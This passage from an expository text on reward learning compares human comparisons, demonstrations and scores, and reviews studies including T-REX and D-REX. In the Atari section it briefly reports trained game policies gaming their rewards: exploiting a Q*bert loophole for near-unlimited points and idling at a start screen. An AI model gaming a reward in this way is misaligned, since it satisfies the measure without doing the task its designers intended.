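where P is the probability that the person prefers the step to nothing. With β = 1, someone who prefers entering the plaza to nothing 12 per cent of the time gives it a reward of −2.

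Most experiments don't offer people an empty clip. If all the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change people's answers, but it can change the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes the reward for each step +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. The constant doesn't affect the best policy if every episode lasts the same number of steps, and Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often fix the length.

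Comparisons can also leave the discount factor γ unknown. Comparisons of single steps could reveal all the delivery robot's rewards but not γ, and the better route depends on both.

Comparisons of whole trajectories don't rule out potential shaping, so they don't determine at which step the reward arrived. This ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy in the same environment, since Skalse and colleagues showed that the comparisons determine every trajectory's return up to one shared constant. Their result assumes that people see everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved that if people see only part of the behaviour, their answers can leave the returns ambiguous even when the program is given exactly what they saw and what they believed about the rest.

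How much error-free comparisons of segments leave open about the reward depends on the environment. Suppose there is one state with two actions, which earn 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice in a row earns as much as taking the second once, so people call it a tie. Only rewards in the same ratio produce that tie, so the comparisons determine everything about the reward except its scale. In another environment, the agent makes one move that earns a positive reward and then earns 0 forever. Every segment that includes the move beats every segment that doesn't, so the comparisons can't show whether the move is worth 5 or 500.

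### Why noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones

As with demonstrations, someone who makes mistakes in the Boltzmann pattern reveals more about the reward than someone who never makes any. Perfect answers reveal only the order of the options (ordinal information), but the frequency of Boltzmann mistakes also reveals how far apart the options are (cardinal information).

Suppose three outcomes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to one person and 10, 1 and 0 to another. With perfect answers, both always prefer the best to the middle outcome and the middle to the worst, so a program can't tell them apart. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, it can:

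| Values | Chooses best over middle | Chooses middle over worst | Value of a 50/50 gamble between best and worst | Should choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 73% | 99.99% | 5 | the sure middle outcome |
| 10, 1, 0 | 99.99% | 73% | 5 | the gamble |

The last two columns show why the difference matters. When actions have uncertain results, choosing well requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that error-free comparisons of returns can't always identify the optimal policy. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one has equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The three outcomes rank in the same order whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the risk is worth taking only when the prize is 11.

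Asking people about the gamble itself would settle the matter even if their answers had no noise, which is why the bottom row of the earlier table leaves so little open. Economists have long used such questions to measure how much people value things. But the questions are harder to ask with video clips, because a clip of the risky action shows only one of its possible results.

Even when outcomes aren't random, the order of segments can mislead if the segments are too short. In a simplified version of another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can either leave at once, for a reward of −5, or take a two-step detour. Single-step comparisons show that each step of the detour is better than leaving at once, whether its reward is −1 or −3. But the whole detour has a reward of −2 in the first case and −6 in the second, so the detour is the better choice only in the first.

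Rankings alone can still reveal a good deal about how much more one option is worth than another when the options combine the same features in different amounts. The owner's three error-free answers placed the plaza penalty between 17 and 24 per cent of the door's value, because they showed how much delay she would accept to avoid the crowd. Comparisons with other lengths of delay would narrow the range further. The three outcomes worth 10, 9 and 0 have no features in common, so ranking them reveals no such trade-off.

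### How much weight the frequencies can bear

Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy answers depends on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. If someone picks the better clip 90 per cent of the time, no matter how much better it is, their choices reveal only the order of the clips, just as error-free choices would.

Smaller departures from the model also change the inferred size of differences in return. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 94 per cent preference implies a difference of 2.75. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random a tenth of the time, which raises the implied difference to 4.5. They added this assumption because they thought that people keep making some mistakes even when one clip is far better, which the basic formula doesn't allow.

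Replacing Gumbel errors with normal ones matters less, but it can still change a decision. For the person with values of 10, 9 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model places the middle outcome 90 per cent of the way from worst to best. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, fitted to the same frequencies, places it at about 86 per cent. Both models lead to the same choice on the 50/50 gamble. But if the gamble offered an 88 per cent chance of the best outcome, a robot using Bradley–Terry would refuse it and a robot using Thurstone–Mosteller would accept it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models.

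Large reward differences are also hard to measure. A preference of 99.99 per cent in the table means about one reversal in 8,100 answers. A hundred answers would probably all agree, and differences of 6, 9 or 900 would then fit about equally well. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any pair, so nobody observes a frequency. A reward model can pool evidence from different pairs that share features, but then its estimate of the size of a reward difference depends on those features as well as on the noise model.

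They also question what the frequencies measure. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as about equally large. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because collecting more answers wouldn't help. The frequency reflects how easily people can see which option is better, not necessarily how much the difference matters.

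Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always pick the language model a developer would most prefer using only choices between pairs of answers. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small improvements worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the second model by two to one.

To measure the sizes of improvements directly, they asked people how much they would hypothetically pay for the better answer, and collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This suggests the amounts contain information that the choices lack, although a model trained on amounts has an advantage at predicting them. They also found that the amounts cluster more tightly than the Bradley–Terry model implies. This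 is weaker evidence, because the Bradley–Terry model describes the noise in judging a given pair, not how the size of improvements varies across pairs.

An easier option is to let people say that an answer is "slightly better" as well as "better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that merging the two grades loses information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model should aim to put answers in the right order, even if its probabilities are inaccurate. The right order is enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but choosing between risky actions also requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

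### What demonstrations and comparisons each leave open

The table below assumes unlimited data, people who fit the stated model exactly, and a known β where their choices are noisy. The comparisons are between whole trajectories that start in the same state.

| Change to the reward | Optimal demonstrations | Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Boltzmann-rational comparisons | Error-free comparisons |
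|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out | Open |
| Potential shaping | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Redistribution over next states | Open | Open | Ruled out | Ruled out only if it changes the order |
| Changing the sizes of differences but not the order of trajectories | Ruled out only if it changes the best actions | Ruled out, unless it is shaping or redistribution | Ruled out, unless it is shaping | Open |

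Comparisons have no advantage over perfect demonstrations for finding the best policy in the demonstrator's environment. An optimal operator who faces the sure outcome and the gamble takes the better one, but error-free comparisons of the outcomes don't reveal which is better. The case for comparisons is stronger when nobody can demonstrate the task well, or when the robot will work in a different environment.

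Demonstrations couldn't distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 for two equally likely outcomes from the same total redistributed as 2 and 0. A person can distinguish them by comparing a clip of each outcome, because the clips tie under the first pair of rewards but not under the second. The comparison also shows which outcome is better, and this still holds if the odds change. But deciding whether the action now beats a sure reward requires knowing how much better that outcome is.

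## Whether comparisons are easier for people than demonstrations or scores

The case for comparisons also rests on the claim that comparing is easier for people than demonstrating a task or giving behaviour a score. These are two separate claims, and "easier" can mean several things. Comparing might take less effort, or let people give more answers per minute. It might make people more consistent, so that they repeat their own answers or agree with one another more often. Each answer might give more information, narrowing down the reward further. The answers might also be more accurate, but researchers can check this only if they know the truth, and people can answer quickly, consistently and with little effort while still being wrong.

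### Comparing and demonstrating

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had twelve people teach a simulated robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by choosing between pairs of trajectories. The arm had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. Afterwards, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is. The researchers compared their answers with those of twelve other people from an earlier study, who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand.

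| Average rating (higher is more demanding) | Comparing | Guiding the arm by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Comparing was less physically demanding than demonstrating, and this was the only statistically significant difference. There was no evidence that comparing was mentally easier or harder, but groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. The reported statistics imply a rough 95 per cent interval for the last row that runs from 9 points in favour of demonstrating to 15 points in favour of comparing.

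Because the two groups took part in different studies, differences in the participants or procedures may explain some of the gap. How much physical effort comparisons save also depends on how people demonstrate, since steering a robot with a joystick takes much less strength than moving its arm. Comparisons also take work to prepare, because someone has to produce the behaviour to compare. Merker and colleagues showed simulations because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm would have been unsafe.

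*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured accuracy by telling seven people which rewards to pursue in a grid world. Each person gave five demonstrations and answered five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Their comparisons were close to optimal, but their demonstrations were less reliable. The program learned better from the demonstrations when it estimated each person's β instead of assuming a value of 1. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrating hard by giving people slippery controls, so the study shows that people can compare well when demonstrating is difficult, but it doesn't show how often demonstrating is that difficult.

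Even when people are equally reliable at demonstrations and comparisons, which is more informative depends on how reliable they are. In simulations with the same β for both, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β. A demonstration is in effect a choice among all possible trajectories, so a careful one rules out many possible rewards. But a careless demonstrator often does things that would be about as likely under any reward. A program that chooses which two trajectories to show people can leave out such uninformative ones.

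### Some pairs are easier than others

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to choose between robot trajectories drawn as arrows over a picture of the scene. In one task, an arm carried coffee across a table with electronics on it. In the other, a delivery robot chose a route over grass, asphalt and other surfaces. For each task, everyone answered six questions from each of three programs, which produced the pairs of trajectories in different ways. CRED, the researchers' own program, draws several plausible rewards from its current belief and computes the best trajectory for each. It then shows the pair whose answer should be most informative, after rearranging the objects or surfaces to bring out the difference.

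| Source of the pairs | Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 (median) | Workload (median, lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Best trajectories under different plausible rewards (CRED) | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| The policy that currently seems best, with random variations | 5.0 | 2.33 |
| Random behaviour in random environments | 4.5 | 2.67 |

Participants compared trajectories in every condition, so these differences come from the pairs they were shown, not the type of feedback. CRED also learned better rewards. In the delivery task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.78, compared with 0.38 for the policy that seemed best and 0.57 for random behaviour. However, the researchers had told participants which behaviour to prefer, so they rated how easy it was to apply a rule, which may be easier than working out one's own preferences.

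An informative question can be easy to answer. The expected information in an answer is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain given the reward. Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two rewards, and the person would choose clip A 95 per cent of the time under one and clip B 95 per cent of the time under the other. The program gives each clip a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, but the person finds the question easy, and her answer provides an expected 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about the reward. If the clips were so alike that she would choose at random under either reward, her answer would be just as unpredictable but would provide no information about the reward.

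This criterion doesn't guarantee easy questions, though. The program that used random behaviour also picked its most informative pairs, but people rated its questions lowest for ease. Tung and colleagues say people found the random trajectories harder to interpret.

Merker and colleagues made questions easier by telling people which feature the robot was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. These explanations reduced participants' workload and improved the learned reward. But some participants disliked focusing on a single feature, and one was unsure how much to prioritise it over the other features.

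### Why scores need a standard

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments with short clips, argues that scoring is hard because people lack an absolute sense of how good an option is. Their judgement depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and a rater who sees one action in isolation has to work out both. Scores also need to be both sensitive to small improvements and very consistent from one occasion to the next, which is difficult.

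In the delivery robot example, the streets earn 7.29 and the plaza 7, so an owner who gives whole marks out of ten would probably give both routes a seven. If she uses decimals, but her scores vary with a standard deviation of half a point, she will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Psychology experiments support the idea that scores that seem absolute depend on context. In five experiments, *How Are Personality Judgments Made?* found that people rated the same person's personality differently depending on how that person's behaviour ranked within a group and where it fell in the group's range. The effect appeared whether people used a seven-point scale, allocated 990 points or chose between two options. In simulated workplaces, it changed whom people hired and how large a bonus they gave.

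Scores for robots could shift in the same way. Early in training, when most trips end in a collision, a slow but safe delivery might get an eight. Once the robot has improved, the same delivery might get a four. A program that puts both scores on one scale would receive conflicting data about the same behaviour. Comparisons largely avoid this problem because the rater sees both trips together.

Goffin and Olson (2011), in *Is It All Relative?*, reviewed research on judgements such as performance ratings and self-reported attitudes. They found evidence that ratings relative to other people are more valid than absolute ones, although researchers in these fields use absolute ratings almost exclusively. In a study of 170 managers, Goffin and colleagues found that comparative appraisals improved predictions of assessment-centre measures beyond what absolute ratings achieved alone.

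This evidence supports giving raters a reference point, but not necessarily limiting them to a choice between two options. The managers' appraisals used a percentile method, which still produces a number. Relative judgements may also take more thought. In *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019) asked people how they had rated their own work. Relative ratings involved an initial evaluation and then a comparison with a reference group, while absolute ratings involved a single, less thorough step. If the extra step is what makes relative ratings more valid, they are more accurate because they take more effort.

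### Tests of scoring against comparing

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They randomly assigned the hundred people doing each task either to enter numbers or to pick the larger of two. To compare the errors, they converted the numbers into choices by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger. For the two tasks without correct answers, the table shows how often people disagreed.

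| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
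| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons produced fewer errors than scores in every task, so people don't seem to compare two things by giving each a number and checking which is larger. If they did, both methods should produce the same errors. The result is compatible with the two steps that Carver and colleagues describe, because the initial evaluation need not be a number. Comparing was also faster in every task, but the times are for whole tasks, and people may have had fewer answers to give when the questions were presented in pairs.

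A score can still contain more information than a comparison. To test whether this outweighs the extra errors people make when scoring, Shah, Parekh and colleagues estimated the true quantities in three tasks from the answers of five workers at a time. For distances between cities, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced workers' errors only slightly, scores gave a slightly lower average squared error, 0.350 against 0.358. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

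They also analysed a model in which both kinds of answer contain normally distributed noise. With either method, the estimation error falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so which method is better depends on the amount of noise in each answer rather than the amount of data. Their upper and lower bounds for comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000, so the theory gives only a rough estimate of the noise threshold at which the better method changes. They recommend measuring the noise first, using a few questions with known answers.

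Most of these tasks concerned facts, and people may judge matters of taste differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of them. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with scores, where 1 means that they ranked the paintings identically. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

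The comparisons took 45,900 answers and the scores took 3,750. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equal. But comparisons within a category couldn't show how a landscape rated against a figure painting, or whether either was good. To set the scale, the researchers used the scores of paintings on which the experts agreed closely.

### Evidence that scoring can be quicker

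*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result on speed and effort for robot clips. In the study, 20 people taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each spent 30 minutes scoring single clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues. On average, people gave 14.0 scores or 8.7 comparisons per minute. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. Policies trained on the scores did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better.

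The study contradicts any general claim that comparing is easier than scoring, but it tested an especially easy kind of scoring, with only two categories. Participants didn't have to decide between a six and a seven, for example. One of the researchers tried two to eight categories and found that three to seven worked better than two or eight, but nobody timed ordinary users with more than two.

Because each comparison covers two clips, people judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when scoring (14.0). In the running task, comparisons took more than twice as long as scores, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to pairs of very similar clips. Using less similar pairs or allowing ties might reduce that difference.

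The researchers were testing their own rating method. Their clearest results in its favour came from one of the researchers acting as the expert and from the best three of the seven participants in each of two tasks. The speed measurements are less of a concern because they included all 20 people.

Their method fits a reward to scores much as other methods fit one to comparisons. The program rescales the predicted returns to run from 0 to 1 and places boundaries between the categories so that each contains as many clips as the person put there. The probability that a clip with rescaled return R belongs to the category between boundaries bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ is proportional to

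exp[−k(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁)],

where k reflects how reliably people score. With two categories and a single boundary b between them, this simplifies to

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(R − b)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula for a comparison between the clip and one exactly on the boundary. Calling a clip "good" is therefore like comparing it with a remembered standard. The rater doesn't have to watch a second clip, but the method works only if the standard stays the same. White and colleagues acknowledge that people may become inconsistent as they tire, and that the method doesn't try to distinguish between clips in the same category.

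*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error (2026)* also found, in a study with eight people, that participants generally did not consider scoring difficult. Some put only one trajectory in certain categories, which leaves a program little evidence about where those categories begin and end.

### When distorted scores matter

In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of how personal standards affect learning. It covers one-off decisions, where an action earns a single reward and nothing follows. If an action's true reward is r, a person's average score for it is h(r), where h can be any function that rises with r and meets some technical conditions. These average scores rank the actions correctly but can distort the gaps between them.

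In their main example, a reward r between 0 and 1 gets an average score of h(r) = r². Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get average scores of 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03. Averaging n scores leaves an error of roughly 1/√n. Converting the average back into a reward means taking its square root, so for rewards near zero the error is roughly 1/n^¼, and halving it takes 16 times as many scores. If people's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model without distortion, the error falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes only four times as many comparisons.

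Scores can do even worse when people have rated some actions only a few times. In this model, extreme scores are more common than under a normal distribution, so a poor action can get a very high average by chance. Ji and colleagues proved that a standard algorithm that penalizes rarely scored actions, if given only the variance of the noise, can still lose a fixed amount of reward however large the dataset.

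These results compare distorted scores with undistorted comparisons. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both, comparisons had no provable advantage. For two actions, they prove that scores require fewer answers than comparisons whenever the noise variance σ² is at most 4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That limit seems to favour scores too much. If the two actions have nearly equal values, n scores estimate the gap between them with a variance of 4σ²/n, while n comparisons do so with a variance of about 4/n. The two methods are therefore about equally precise when σ² is 1. Scores can easily meet either limit because comparisons are very unreliable under this model. With β = 1 and values between 0 and 1, people choose the best possible action over the worst only 73 per cent of the time.

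For other values of β, comparisons estimate the gap with a variance of about 4/(β²n), so the break-even standard deviation of a score is 1/β. Suppose someone picks the better of two clips 73 per cent of the time when they are one point apart on a ten-point scale. For clips of similar quality, one of her comparisons then gives as much information as one score with a standard deviation of one point. If watching clips takes most of her time, she can score two clips in about the time it takes to compare them, and the break-even point rises to about 1.4 points.

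Ji and colleagues infer that comparisons probably contain less bias and noise than scores, because comparisons have worked well in practice. The crowdsourcing results also suggest this. But a training method can succeed for many reasons, so measuring the noise directly would provide stronger evidence.

### Feedback on language models

When people judge long texts, they spend much of their time reading, so asking only for a choice saves little effort over asking for more detailed feedback. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans (2025)* found that annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two responses, and 455 seconds, or 9 per cent longer, to choose and also mark the passages they liked and disliked. After a language model rewrote the disliked passages, the extra marking yielded an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one. Whitfill and Slocum asked people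 how much they would pay for a better answer, and those people estimated that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than simply choosing.

Comparing may not be faster than scoring when there is a lot to read. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments (2026)*, eight people spent about ten seconds on each caption, and comparisons were not significantly faster than scores. But comparisons produced higher agreement, and participants described them as more natural and less ambiguous.

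Researchers also use language models as judges, with mixed results. *MENLO (2025)* reports that showing models both responses at once improved their preference accuracy by up to 18 per cent. The models still graded each response, so the improvement came from having a reference point rather than from replacing grades with choices. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information (2025)* found that models scoring one response at a time tended to give high marks even to the worse ones, which led to frequent ties.

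By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech (2026)* found no significant difference between scoring and comparing. *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)* found that when models gave two responses almost equal scores but were forced to choose between them, they often changed their verdicts on repeated trials. A forced choice can therefore produce a winner where there is no real difference, but none of these results shows how people would behave.

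*Peering Through Preferences (2023)* compared the scores human annotators gave to responses seen one at a time with the scores they gave to responses seen in pairs. In 58 per cent of 500 cases, the two sets of scores disagreed about which response was better or whether the two were tied. The researchers suggest that annotators pay attention to different qualities when they see a second response. If so, the two methods partly measure different things, and the disagreement doesn't show which is closer to what people want.

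People don't always agree with their own comparisons, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time, or 74 per cent when they had first called it "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". If we ignore ties and treat all the questions as equally hard, a repeat rate of 68 per cent means people give their usual answer about 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

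## Experiments that learn from ranked poor demonstrations

People who sometimes contradict their own comparisons can still be right often enough to show which of several poor attempts at a task went better. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues used rankings of this kind to train policies that outperformed every attempt in the training data. The claim that preference-based methods handle poor demonstrations better than IRL comes largely from their T-REX and D-REX methods and a Bayesian version published in 2020.

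### From a ranking to a policy

T-REX, short for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, has four steps:

1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best.
2. The program repeatedly picks two demonstrations and cuts a segment of the same length from each.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each state. The program adjusts the network with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that segments from higher-ranked demonstrations tend to have higher totals.
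4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward.

Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, but they contain thousands of pairs of segments, which is enough to train a network. However, each segment gets the rank of its whole demonstration, even if it shows a good attempt going badly. For video games, Brown and colleagues also required the segment from the better game to start no earlier than the other one. Without this rule, the opening of a good game, when little has happened, could count as better than the end of a worse game.

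Suppose the delivery robot's owner ranks three trips from worst to best, and the robot stopped in the plaza for six, four and two steps respectively. Time in the plaza explains the ranking, so T-REX gives the plaza a low reward. A robot trained on that reward won't stop there at all, which is better than all three trips. Maximum-entropy IRL would instead fit a reward that reproduces the average stop of four steps. But if the robot also passed closer to people on the trips with shorter stops, T-REX might learn to reward passing close to people.

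### Atari games and simulated robots

To get demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on each of eight Atari games, with the true score as its reward, saved it at 12 stages of training, and recorded one game from each stage. They ranked the recordings by true score, but hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. The table compares T-REX with GAIL, an adversarial method that they treated as the leading form of IRL. In GAIL, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns to behave so that the classifier cannot tell them apart.

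| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It scored zero in Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies.

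These scores are the best of three training runs for each method. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of three will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. That can't explain a score of 221 against 32, but it could matter for Seaquest. The Q*bert score is also misleading, because the policy found a repeatable way to earn points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations showed this trick, and the learned reward predicted true scores poorly in that game.

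GAIL's failure is weak evidence of how IRL copes with poor demonstrations, because adversarial IRL has also failed with good ones. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Tucker, Gleave and Russell in which it failed on Atari games despite near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Brown and colleagues also gave GAIL better data than they gave T-REX, using ten games from the stage that produced the best demonstration.

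The robot experiments are more informative because they varied the quality of the demonstrations and averaged the results over five training runs. The goal was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. In the table, "worst 9" means the nine lowest-scoring recordings from the agent's training, and the numbers are distances travelled in the simulator's units.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL | Policy trained on the true reward |
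|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

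On HalfCheetah, T-REX improved on the demonstrations at every level of quality, but better demonstrations produced a much better policy. The robot crawled in the worst nine demonstrations, and T-REX learned a faster crawl from them. On Ant, T-REX did far worse than the best of the 40 demonstrations, and its learned reward correlated less well with the true reward.

The rankings in both sets of experiments came from the true score, which designers wouldn't have if they needed to learn the reward. Brown and colleagues therefore also ranked the robot recordings in the order the agent made them, and got similar results in most cases. This removes the need for scores, but it depends on the agent improving at the true task over time. T-REX can also tolerate some mistakes in the ranking.

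They also tried demonstrations by novice human players, using 12 recordings for each of five Atari games and again ranking them by true score. T-REX beat the best player in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored below the best player in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Like Hero, both games involve navigating a maze while balancing several objectives.

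### Making rankings by adding noise

D-REX, or disturbance-based reward extrapolation, needs no human rankings. It clones the demonstrator's policy, then makes the clone act at random a fraction ε of the time. It ranks trajectories with less noise above those with more, and T-REX learns a reward from these rankings. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues used five noise levels, from 2 to 100 per cent, and recorded 20 games at each.

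To justify the ranking, they assume that the clone picks the best action with the same probability q in every state. If there are many possible actions, a random choice is almost always wrong, so the share of wrong actions is about

1 − q(1 − ε).

With q = 0.6, the clone errs 40 per cent of the time without noise, 70 per cent when ε is 0.5 and nearly always when ε is 1. In two robot tasks and seven Atari games, average scores did fall almost steadily as noise increased. But the demonstrations again came from partly trained agents, whose mistakes may differ from people's.

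Habits are a problem for D-REX. The delivery operator takes the plaza on 70 per cent of trips, so a clone that copies her most common choice always takes it and earns 7. If the clone tosses a coin instead, it earns about 7.15. Adding noise therefore improves the clone, but D-REX ranks noisier trips lower, so it gets the order wrong.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour, but this operator's are not. Even a demonstrator who is much better than random overall can have a bad habit. Since D-REX tends to reward whatever is more common in the less noisy trajectories, it may reward the habit along with the skill. Pan and colleagues also doubt that noise always makes performance worse in complex tasks.

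The programs received one demonstration for each robot task and ten for each game. The last column of the next table gives the scores of a policy that Brown and colleagues trained with a constant reward of 1 per time step.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
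| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. GAIL scored even higher than D-REX on Hopper, with 2,700. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited what Brown and colleagues describe as a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. D-REX improved on the best demonstration by an average of 39 per cent across the other six Atari games.

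### Rewards for staying alive

The last column shows that the best demonstration can be easy to beat. A policy that learned only to stay alive, with no information from any demonstration, beat it in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. The demonstrations in the T-REX experiments were weaker, and the same survival scores exceed the best of them in five of the seven games that the two papers share, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. The survival policy also outscored T-REX itself in Beam Rider. T-REX beat the survival policy in the other six games and D-REX beat it in all but Pong, so both usually learned more than how to stay alive.

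Comparisons of equally long segments can't determine whether staying alive is good. In the Atari experiments, both methods passed the learned reward through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, so every extra step earned a positive reward, whatever the ranking implied. This was sensible for games in which good players last longer, but the preference for survival came from the designers rather than the rankings.

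It also led to failures. Some policies stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards, so Brown and colleagues added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below everything else in D-REX. They acknowledge that these recordings encode some knowledge of the task, so the improvement didn't come from the demonstrations and noise alone.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

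Brown and colleagues also proved a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and let d be the largest difference between the learned policy and the best policy in any discounted feature count. If the sizes of the feature weights add up to at most 1, the learned policy beats the demonstrator's average whenever

best return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

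A reward error of e at every step adds up to at most e + γe + γ²e + … = e / (1 − γ). The bound doubles this because the errors could make the best policy look worse and the learned policy look better. An error of 0.01 therefore contributes up to 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and up to 2 when γ = 0.99.

If d is 0.1 and the demonstrator falls 0.5 short of the best return, the condition holds at the lower discount factor and fails at the higher one. But the largest possible return also grows with the discount factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it is 10 at the lower factor and 100 at the higher one, so the error term is 2 per cent of the largest possible return in both cases.

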